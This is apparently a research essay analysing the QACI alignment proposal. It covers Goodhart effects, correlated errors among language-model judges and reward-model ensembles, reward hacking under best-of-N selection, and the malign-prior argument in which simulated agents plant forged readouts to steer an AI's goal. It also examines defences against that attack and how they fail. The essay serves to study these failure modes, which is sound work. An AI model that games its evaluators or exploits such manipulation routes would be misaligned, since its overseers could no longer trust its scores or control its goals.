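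The difference comes from how a high total is most likely to arise. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five, so a high total is very unlikely to come entirely from one component. The most likely high scorers have some real value and some luck. With heavy tails, an extreme value has a fair chance of being much more extreme, so a huge total most likely combines one huge error with an ordinary real value. Thomas and Kwa apply this to a plan for getting alignment research out of an untrusted AI by sampling documents until one gets a very high human rating. If the raters' errors are heavy-tailed and the documents' real quality is not, the top-rated document may be no better than a random one.

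El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by tracking the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades very slowly as selection tightens. With power-law errors, which are especially heavy-tailed, it can turn negative, so that a higher score predicts a worse result. Their rule of thumb for power-law errors is that a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal justifies selecting no more narrowly than the top 49%, and that selecting from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Choosing one action out of 2^1000 is far more selective than either.

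In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. One model's scores for 16,000 short texts from a chatbot were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but still consistent with light tails. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

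Yet earlier research had found that optimising hard against reward models lowers the true quality of replies. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on the true value, V. In their example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get no error. The top scorers are then nearly all mediocre options with large positive errors, and selecting harder never raises their average V above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. Selection stops helping in either case.) An average over readouts would behave like this if the garbage functions disagreed strongly about ordinary actions and agreed on a middling score for the best ones.

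A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post had already objected that independence is implausible, because a measure usually works in the conditions that inspired it and fails elsewhere. For example, smiles are a good sign of happiness, but they stop being one if imitation people outnumber real ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. When goal and error are both normal, the expected true value of the top scorers is their measured score multiplied by

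(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, which is negative if errors tend to be high where true value is low. With c at zero and b a quarter of a, 80% of a high score is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the true value keeps rising even though its correlation with the score fades away.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. When only a tiny share of the averaged readouts are true, the error may well vary more, and the formula then allows true value to fall as the measured score rises. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for every point of measured score. Independent noise keeps c at zero, so this would require many readouts to share a bias. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest averaging several measures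 to reduce the variance of the error, which is the hope behind QACI, but they leave this to future work.

Recent experiments on chatbots look more like the dependent case than the independent one. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies and a reward model picks one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with up to 512 replies. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 replies. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Independent normal errors would not cause a fall, since a higher score would still mean a better reply on average. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to unusual replies, which appear more often in larger samples and which the reward model never learned to judge.

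The proposed remedy is a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. When it predicts badly, the reply is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from the reply's score. This raised accuracy at 512 replies to 81.1% on the maths problems. On the harder tasks, the combined score reached 11.0%, while choosing the least unusual reply without using the reward model's score reached 22.1%, so adding that score made the results worse. QACI would struggle to use this method, because the method needs typical cases on which the scores are known to be reasonable.

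### What limiting the scores fixes

QACI requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the heavy-tailed case. No readout can move an action's average by more than its own weight, and σ can't exceed 0.5. If the readouts are also independent, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of a noise term larger than t is at most exp(−2t² × N_eff), whatever distributions the individual scores follow. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in their model.

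The readouts' scores have to be limited, not just the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a case where the goal lies between 0 and 1 but the error follows an exponential distribution and can be any size. Selection raises the true value at first, but then the value levels off. If the errors are large, it levels off close to 0.5, which is what a random choice would get.

But limiting the scores doesn't change the effective number or the number of actions. Every figure in the table above already assumes scores between 0 and 1, and the meaningless readouts still obscure the true ones in three of its four rows.

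The limit on scores also applies to the true readouts. A person whose answer holds a thousandth of the weight can't make up for it by giving a good action a score of a million. Nor can the person veto a disastrous action, because scoring it 0 instead of 0.5 lowers its average by only 0.0005, less than half of what the luckiest action gains from noise in the 100-million example. Kwa and colleagues describe a related problem with a stock-trading agent. Profits really are heavy-tailed, so if the agent's rewards stop at a fixed limit, enormous gains or losses beyond it don't change its reward. In Atari games, however, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1 without ill effects.

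Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimisation because developers can't know beforehand how much is too much. That depends on the tails of an error they can't measure. In QACI the tails are under control, but the designers still wouldn't know the true share or the effective number, so they couldn't tell how many actions the AI could safely choose between.

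They could still reduce that number. With an effective number of 100 million, the lead in the running example exceeds the largest noise term for actions of up to about 210 bits, or 26 characters. That is too short for a program that builds a better AI, but more than enough to pick one from a list that people had prepared and checked.

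## Meaningless readouts that share a bias

The estimates of how much weight the true readouts need assumed that the meaningless ones err independently. If the meaningless readouts tend even slightly to err in the same direction, the estimates change a great deal.

### The variance of a correlated average

Suppose that N meaningless readouts have equal weight, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ, and so covariance ρσ². The variance of their sum adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Averaging divides the sum by N, and therefore its variance by N²:

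variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term vanishes as N grows, but the first stays. The average of N independent readouts would have a variance of σ²/N, so N correlated readouts are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.01, that limit is 100, and a hundred readouts are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, while ten thousand are equivalent to about 99.

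*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains the limit by splitting each readout's error into a part shared by all readouts, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that readout. Averaging cancels only the specific parts. The shared part can change which action scores highest unless it raises every action's score equally. Unequal weights change only the second term of the formula, replacing 1/N with 1/N_eff.

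In the running example, the true readouts put the better of two actions ahead by 0.0005, which is 12 standard deviations with 100 million effective readouts. If the meaningless readouts have a correlation ρ of 0.01, the lead falls to about 0.012 standard deviations, and picking the action that comes out ahead is barely better than tossing a coin. The share of true readouts would have to rise from 0.1% to about 14% to restore a lead of two standard deviations. If the share stays at 0.1%, even an infinite pool gives a lead of two standard deviations only when ρ is below about four in ten million.

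### The miracle of aggregation

Political scientists and economists have debated the same assumption. In 1964, Philip Converse argued that most people's political views lack structure and stability, which seems to make majority opinion a poor guide for governments. The usual reply, which economists call the miracle of aggregation, is that individual errors cancel out, so the public as a whole behaves as if it were well informed.

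*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) supported the reply with American surveys going back to 1935. Of 1,128 questions that pollsters had asked more than once, 58% showed no change of six percentage points or more. Opinion swung back and forth on only 18% of the questions asked often enough to detect such swings. Page and Shapiro attributed this stability partly to random errors and temporary changes of mind that cancel out across many people.

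A small informed minority can decide a majority vote if everyone else's errors really are random. Suppose a million people vote on a question and 1% of them know the right answer. Those 10,000 voters put the right side ahead by 10,000 votes. If the other 990,000 vote by flipping fair coins, the standard deviation of their margin is only about 995 votes. The right side's expected lead is therefore about ten standard deviations, and it practically never loses.

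Now suppose the uninformed voters lean 51 to 49 towards the wrong answer. On average they give it a margin of 19,800 votes, and it wins by about 9,800 once the informed votes are counted, again with near certainty. The informed voters lose their advantage when the lean reaches about 50.5 to 49.5, and adding more voters in the same proportions doesn't help.

Such a lean would be hard to notice by comparing individual voters. If the uninformed voters lean 51 to 49 on every question, and the favored side varies at random, the correlation between two of them is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. That correlation is still enough to make 990,000 of them worth fewer than 2,500 independent voters.

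In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that real voters' errors share a bias and "do not cancel each other out; they compound". In one survey the essay cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while 14% named Social Security. In another, 47% of the public said that too many immigrants were a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, but 80% of economists said this was not a reason at all. Differences in income, job security and politics explained little of the overall gap between economists and the public. *Majorities Against Utility* (Caplan, 2008) again concludes that voters' errors tend to be systematic.

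The immigration example relies on economists being right. The budget example doesn't, because its answer is known, and neither does research by Scott Althaus that Caplan describes in the lecture notes *Ignorance, Irrationality, and Aggregation*. Althaus estimated what people would think if everyone had the political knowledge of the best-informed respondents. Average opinion almost always moved noticeably, whereas it would have stayed the same if uninformed errors cancelled. Knowledge also tended to shift different groups in the same direction. This doesn't prove that knowledge causes the shift, because well-informed people might differ from others in ways that Althaus's method missed.

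A shared bias is as stable as the truth, so the stability Page and Shapiro found could come from either. They suspected that American news was slanted, for example towards nationalism and the policies of the party in power, which would push many people's errors in the same direction.

For QACI, the equivalent of the 51–49 lean is that the garbage functions score some rival action higher on average. In the running example, an average difference of just over 0.0005, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to outweigh the true readouts.

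### Errors that language models share

Researchers can measure shared errors in language models because many models answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

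Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 test items, and their majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

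Any group of judges will make some of the same errors because some items are harder than others, but difficulty accounted for at most about a third of the shortfall on each of Kohli's three main datasets. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 on the same items.

More capable models don't necessarily help. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were small open models. The same researchers tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and weak models made different mistakes, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that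 of the three top models alone.

The pattern extends to other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors in forecasting had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The table shows the formula's result for each panel.

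| Panel | Judges or forecasters | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Kohli, main dataset | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

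A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best one scored 90.5% alone. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

Models can all fail together more often than their average correlation suggests, and when they do, no rule for choosing among their answers can succeed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 leading models on open-ended questions in maths, code and science. It found that estimates based on pairwise correlation understated, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, how often all the models failed together.

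Shared errors also affect which models a judge favours. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors.

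These correlations don't transfer to QACI's garbage functions, which haven't learned from the same texts or been given the same difficult questions. But the running example requires a correlation below four in ten million, and nobody has shown that the correlation between garbage functions is even close to that low.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers have tried to stop chatbots from exploiting errors in a reward model by training several reward models and combining their scores. If one model scores a reply too highly, the others may not. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles often reduced the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found a benefit, but some kinds of exploitation persisted because every member of the ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the first phase of training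 than when they differed only in the final phase.

Later designs often save computation by having the members share most of one network. Among the methods that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, members that each had small adjustments within the network resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in a final scoring layer. This fits the formula if the extra differences lower the correlation between members' errors.

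*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same limit in a language model trained on grade-school maths using scores from a panel of models. The panel's scores were smoother than a single evaluator's, but accuracy still fell after an initial rise, while the panel's scores kept rising. The model seemed to have found strategies that earned high scores from all the evaluators.

Afrin and Shihab tested selection without further training. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems, and evaluators scored them to choose the best one. Averaging five evaluators' scores selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average, and it reduced the inflation in the chosen solution's score. More elaborate ways of combining the five did not clearly select better solutions than the plain average. Few of the solutions were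 correct, so the test could have missed modest differences.

An ensemble's scores can't reveal how large its shared error is. To prove this, Afrin and Shihab add an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each reply and subtract the same amount from every evaluator's error. The scores and the disagreement between evaluators stay the same, even though the shared error has changed. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors.

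### Removing a bias by symmetry

A shared bias can sometimes be cancelled without being measured. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake worried that arbitrary details of how programs are encoded "could dominate most of the signal". Leake presented each pair of actions in both orders and suggested that adding more "symmetries" might cancel the noise.

Swapping the order of the actions cancels the effect of position, as it did for Kirin's classifier, but no other effect. Suppose a readout adds three points to whichever action comes first, and one point to action A in either order. A leads by four points when it comes first and trails by two when it comes second, so it leads by one on average, whether that point reflects the person's values or another bias.

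Many encoding biases would survive the swap. A computer stores an action as a string of bits, and a simple garbage function might score actions by counting the ones. It gives the same action the higher score in either order. A different symmetry would remove this bias. Each action is presented once as it is and once with every bit flipped, and the person is told which version they are seeing. An action with 600 ones out of 1,000 has 400 when flipped, so its average score is 500, like every other 1,000-bit action. The garbage function becomes a constant readout, while the person can undo the flip and judge the action as before.

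But a function that checks whether the first two bits match gives the same result after the flip, so its bias remains. Leake's sketch specifies no symmetries beyond the swap, but one could in principle use every possible pattern of flips. Each action would then appear once as every possible string of its length, and any function that depended only on the string would become constant. QACI's definition could include all 2^1000 versions of a 1,000-bit action, though no computer could list them.

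Even this wouldn't remove every encoding bias. With a little more code, a garbage function can use the pattern to undo the flips, then count the ones and still favour the same actions. It also wouldn't change which garbage functions are short in the chosen programming language and so carry the most weight.

### What order-swapping does for AI judges

Language-model judges provide a practical test of the simplest symmetry, swapping the order of the options, and their verdicts often depend heavily on that order. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that eight judges failed to adjust their verdicts correctly after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the best judge failed 24% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported rates from 25% to 76% for three smaller models. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the rate reached 56% for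 GPT-5.2 on one dataset.

Adding more judges won't remove a bias they all share. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges from different companies, and all of them favoured the answer shown second. When a judge chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second position 64% of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% for GPT-4o-mini and 99.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the order of the answers cancels this bias, while polling all three judges in a single order would preserve it.

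In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias in four families of open models, which chose the first reply 78% of the time. Swapping the order of the replies changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Random indecision can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that independently picks its preferred reply with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

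When judges only name a winner, swapping can also hide the real preference of a judge with a strong position bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual rule, which counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. Under that rule, the readout that adds three points for position would produce a tie despite its one-point preference for A. Averaging the scores would preserve that preference.

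After swapping, Awuni and colleagues still found that judges favoured replies from their own model family. On average, a judge's support for its own family's replies was 6.7 percentage points higher than the other judges' support for them. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Likewise, reversing the order of the answer labels in Kohli's experiment barely changed the number of independent judges that the nine were worth, from 2.18 to 2.15. Their shared errors came from how they understood the sentences, which the reversal didn't change.

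Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that removing position bias doesn't necessarily bring judges closer to human ratings, partly because other biases remain.

Swapping, flipping and relabelling can cancel a bias that depends on how an action is presented, if the different presentations balance it exactly, but not a bias that depends on what the action does. For example, if the garbage functions in QACI tend to favour plans with simple effects, those plans will keep their advantage in every order and encoding. The same is true of an action that someone has deliberately built readouts to favour.

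## Readouts built to mislead

Planted readouts are the most dangerous source of shared bias, because whoever builds them chooses which action they favour. In an ordinary rating scheme, they come from identifiable people, such as a shop owner who pays for fake reviews. QACI's readouts are programs in a mathematical sum, and nobody can add one. But in 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some programs in a sum like this could contain agents trying to change the result.

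### Agents inside simple programs

Christiano's argument is about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction. It takes every program that reproduces the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and adds up their weighted predictions of what comes next.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) explains the argument using programs that predict what a person will type. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and read off the typing at the right place. The second may well be shorter, because the beginning of a universe is easier to describe than a person. A third could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours and displaying the result somewhere easy to find. If that universe has simpler laws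 than ours, the third program could be the shortest.

Its inhabitants would then have some control over the prediction. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that programs containing them carry a lot of weight. They can then work out which places a short program would probably read, and display correct predictions there. When an important decision comes up, they can switch to whatever predictions would make the predictor's users act as the inhabitants want.

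Xu estimates how short such a program could be. The shortest known program for the Game of Life takes 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output. The 8 bytes are a guess based on small patterns that grow or copy themselves, so Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total. Even 1,000 bytes is far less than the million or so that Xu thinks it would take to single out an important decision in our world.

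The agents also gain by specialising. They only need to predict well in worlds where someone uses a version of the prior that favours their universe, and Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds are like this. Within those worlds, they only need to predict well for important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Ignoring all other cases multiplies their weight in these ones by a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

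### Objections and replies

Xu gives two reasons to doubt that these civilisations' opposing goals would make their efforts cancel out and so limit the harm they do. First, weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest civilisation that cares about a decision may outweigh all the others. Second, even if a hundred civilisations had equal weight, each could choose to act with a probability of just 1%. Each would then get a hundredth of the available influence on average, instead of wasting its effort on opposing the rest.

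A program that predicts correctly and then cheats only has to contain the laws and starting state of the agents' universe. The agents think of cheating themselves, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. This answers another objection, that such a program must be longer than one that always predicts correctly.

It is harder to explain how the agents could know where to display their predictions. The rule that determines what a program outputs leaves no trace inside the simulated universe. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic describes a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence could reduce. Christiano replies that the agents can ignore the rules nobody could control and influence many of the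 others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building vast numbers of cameras. A competing honest rule, which reads one particular camera on Earth, is also very complicated.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) partly accepts the argument after initially doubting it. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the universe, so it gives low probability to the data coming from a robot's sensors rather than, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which agents simulate only decision-makers makes such data more likely, and so gains weight. Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the agents would have to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, have enormous computing power and care about worlds they could never visit. The hypothesis also loses weight each time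 an important moment passes without interference.

A predictor that expected to be part of its universe would avoid this mistake but could still be manipulated. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that aliens could build copies of that predictor too, feed them plausible data and then add a manipulative message.

The argument in David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) doesn't use the universal prior. In Matolcsi's story, humans ask an AI whether their president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to them. The AI concludes that simulated copies of itself far outnumber the real one, so it predicts the outcome that the simulators would want to reward. Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by how much depends on the decision there, since a decision in a short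 simulation affects very little. QACI's weights don't take the stakes into account.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the universal prior hostile agents would control, but QACI would be an unusually attractive target. Xu discusses a last-resort plan in which humanity uses the prior to construct a goal that controls the entire future, and expects that goal to represent the values of some simulated universe. QACI uses a similar sum to construct such a goal.

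### Leake's defences

To mislead QACI, an adversary has to produce copies of the question file and the identifying files, together with a signed answer, in places that short location programs will find. It doesn't have to predict anything. Nobody could guess a random file of several gigabytes, but Leake worries that aliens could use quantum randomness to generate every possible file, each in some branch of their universe. The branch with the matching file would be a tiny fraction of their universe, but the branch of our universe in which the computer generated that file is also a tiny fraction of ours. The file's length may therefore not protect against this attack.

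QACI prefers the match closest in time, but it applies this preference to each location program separately, which weakens it. A program that reads laptop memory finds the person's answer and ignores later ones. A program that reads clumps of matter can't find the laptop file, so its closest match could be something an AI wrote in the stars centuries later. The question and answer locations share a description, which favours answers stored in the same way as the question and so makes such a program less likely to dominate. The shared description doesn't help against aliens who forge both files and place them a second apart.

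Leake also requires the person to come before the AI. Another file identifies the AI, and this file must lie in the causal future of the answer. The idea comes from PreDCA, an earlier proposal in which an AI would locate whoever launched it and adopt that person's goals. The requirement should stop the AI from planting answers after its launch. It doesn't exclude a different AI that someone launches during the counterfactual week, which Leake lists as an open problem, or aliens who forge the entire sequence of events.

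Leake mainly hopes that the person will find a decision theory suited to dealing with aliens during the extra thinking time that QACI provides. But that would help only if the person's answer already had enough weight to affect the outcome. Xu also considers a defence that lets precise historical details determine the programming language that sets the weights. Agents who couldn't predict the choice of language wouldn't know whether their universe would count as simple. This defence fails if the agents can simulate our history accurately enough.

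### Bargaining instead of averaging

An example shows why a bargaining rule, such as the threat-resistant Rose that Leake suggests, might help a minority. Suppose the person holds 0.1% of the weight and a forger holds 99.9%. The chosen action divides a resource between them, and each one's scoring function returns their share. The weighted average score is highest when the forger gets everything.

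John Nash's bargaining rule, which is much older than Rose, multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the weighted version, each gain is first raised to the power of that party's weight. If both get nothing without an agreement, the product here is

x^0.001 × (1 − x)^0.999

where x is the person's share. It is highest when x is 0.001, so the person gets 0.1% of the resource. The person could do much better if the two wanted different things, because the forger would lose little by giving way. Xu likewise allows that, if agents in different universes can trade, the resulting goal "might contain some fraction of human values".

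Nash's rule rewards threats, because a party can get better terms by making the lack of an agreement worse for the others. A threat-resistant rule would remove that incentive, but QACI also has a problem with vetoes, because Nash's product is zero if any party gains nothing. For each action, an unrestricted pool contains some garbage function that scores it 0, so the product is zero for every action. Leake replaces the average with Rose but doesn't explain how Rose would treat functions that aren't negotiating for anything.

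### Discarding the extremes

A simpler filter drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that this works best in one setting. Equally accurate experts each report whether an event is likely or unlikely, but up to k of them are adversaries who know the truth and can collude. Dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest gives the smallest possible worst-case error, compared with an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related.

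The proof applies only when the adversaries' share, γ, is below a limit that depends on the experts' accuracy. The adversaries add an error of order γ ÷ (1 − 2γ). This expression is 0.125 when they make up 10% of the experts, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. At 50%, dropping k reports from each end leaves nothing to average. Trimming therefore doesn't help when the true readouts are a small minority of the pool.

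### Finding a reliable minority

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a manager can find the best items in a large collection even when only a minority of raters are reliable, if the manager also scores a few items. Each rater scores a random selection of items. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that they agree with the manager on average and make independent errors. The other raters know exactly how the reliable ones behave, and they can collude and give any ratings they like.

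The method uses the agreement among reliable raters. If every rater scored every item, the reliable raters would form a large block of similar rows in the table of ratings. The table could hold at most 1/α separate blocks of that size, so the manager could rate a few items and keep the block that best matches those ratings.

In practice most of the table is empty, and two raters have rarely scored the same item. So the algorithm constructs a second table that marks each rater's likely favourites. It looks for the table that best fits the available ratings while limiting the nuclear norm, a quantity that tends to be small when many rows repeat the same few patterns. Limiting the norm lets the algorithm pool information from raters who have no items in common. Each row can mark only a fixed number of favourites, because otherwise a spammer could gain influence by giving top marks to half the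 items when only a tenth deserve them. The algorithm then finds the rows that best match the manager's ratings, averages them and turns the result into a single selection.

Let β be the fraction of items the manager wants, and ε the acceptable shortfall in their average quality. The method succeeds with 99% probability if each rater scores a number of items of order

1 ÷ (βα³ε⁴)

and the manager scores a number of order log(1/(αβε)) ÷ (βε²). When there are as many items as raters, neither number depends on how many there are.

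The bound on each rater's work grows quickly as α shrinks. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.01 raises 1/α³ from 8 to a million, which multiplies the bound by 125,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think this bound is probably not the best possible, and suggest that the true requirement might be closer to log(1/α) ÷ (min(α, β) × ε²). If so, and if β is 0.1, the same change in α would multiply each rater's work by only about 66. The manager's own work less than doubles with this change when β and ε are both 0.1.

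QACI's readouts score every possible action, so the number of ratings per readout is not an obstacle in principle, but QACI lacks the manager.

### Why a minority needs outside help

The manager's ratings are necessary when α is below one half. Suppose the adversaries imitate the honest raters but shuffle the items, so that an imitator gives item 7 the score an honest rater would give item 1, and so on. The imitators are as numerous as the honest raters, agree with each other just as closely and make the same kinds of error, so no method that uses only the raters' scores can tell which group is honest.

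If α is 0.01, the pool has room for 99 groups of imitators, and a method that had to choose one group would be right 1% of the time. More ratings wouldn't help. Only information from outside the pool, such as the manager's opinion of a few items, can distinguish the real group from the imitators.

Wyeth quotes a similar argument by Wei Dai, in which a civilisation in a universe with our physics runs a trillion simulations of our planet, each identical to the original until some crucial event. Each simulation might be about as simple to describe as the real planet, so the original would hold roughly a trillionth of the weight. In QACI's case, the copies would also contain the right files in the right order, and could differ from the original only in the person's answer. The defences based on timing could not then distinguish them from the original, and only a difference in program length or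 running time could favour the original.

### A short list with one right answer

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what an algorithm can still achieve without outside help when only a fraction α of the data is real and the rest is arbitrary. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. Fake points that resemble the real ones can't shift an estimate very far, and fake points that lie far away form their own clusters, which the algorithm can treat as separate answers.

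The best estimate on the list for the mean of the real data has an error of order σ ÷ √α, apart from logarithmic factors. Here σ is the standard deviation of the real data in the direction they vary most. If σ is 0.5 and we ignore constants, the error is about 0.7 when α is 0.5 and 5 when α is 0.01.

A data point can be a readout's list of scores, one for each action. The error is then the square root of the sum of the squared errors in those scores. With 10,000 actions, an error of 5 could mean that every score is off by 0.05, which might be tolerable. It could also mean that 25 scores are off by 1 and the rest are exact. An AI that picks the top-scoring action might well pick one of those 25.

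Charikar and colleagues use a small set of verified data to choose from the list, a setup they call the semi-verified model. Choosing among m answers takes on the order of log m verified points. If each point ruled out half of the remaining answers, 7 points would be enough for a list of 100, and 40 for a list of a trillion.

A longer list of answers can also replace verified points. If three verified points would be enough to solve a problem, an algorithm that has none can draw three untrusted points at random, solve the problem as if they were real, add the answer to the list, and repeat. When α is 0.01, about one draw in a million consists entirely of real points, so a few million draws will probably put a correct answer on the list.

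Later research has made the best answer on the list more accurate. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in every direction, earlier efficient methods had an error of at least about √log(1/α). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a longer list can reduce the error to any chosen ε. The list needs about

exp(log²(1/α) ÷ ε²)

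answers, apart from a constant in the exponent, and they show that no method can do substantially better. If α is 0.25, ε is 0.1 and the constant is 1, the list has about 10^83 answers.

Choosing from such a list takes on the order of log(list length)/ε² trusted points, or about 19,000 in this example. Estimating the mean from trusted points alone would take about 100 per dimension of the data. The method therefore needs less trusted data than this once there are more than about 200 dimensions, but the list is too long to write out in practice.

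### When the true share is minute

Without a trusted check, a method can at best return a list that includes the right answer. If α is the true share of the pool, the list must have at least about 1/α entries, because the adversaries can create that many equally convincing groups. When α is a trillionth, the list needs about a trillion entries, and nothing in the pool favors one entry over another.

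A civilisation that can simulate the person could defeat a trusted check on QACI's readouts. In such a check, the person would score a few dozen test actions before the launch, and QACI would reject every readout that disagreed. The civilisation would already know the test actions and the scores, so it could plant a readout that agrees on all of them and misleads elsewhere. Steinhardt and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem because its manager rates items after everyone else has finished, so the adversaries can't adapt to those ratings.

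Keeping the test actions secret would not solve the problem either. A readout that gives a false score to one action in a billion would pass 40 random tests almost every time. This hardly matters when choosing a large set of items, since their average quality stays high. But a single false score can lead an AI that searches 2^1000 actions for the highest score to choose a bad action.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

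An AI could act only when all the leading candidates approve, instead of choosing one from the list. A commenter on Xu's post proposed something like this for an AI with conflicting motives. The AI would keep searching until it found a plan that seemed good in every way, or stop and let a human supervisor decide. Another commenter replied that some small conflict will always remain, so an AI that pauses for every one will never act. But if it tolerates small conflicts, hostile hypotheses will win, because they can be astronomically more likely than the truth.

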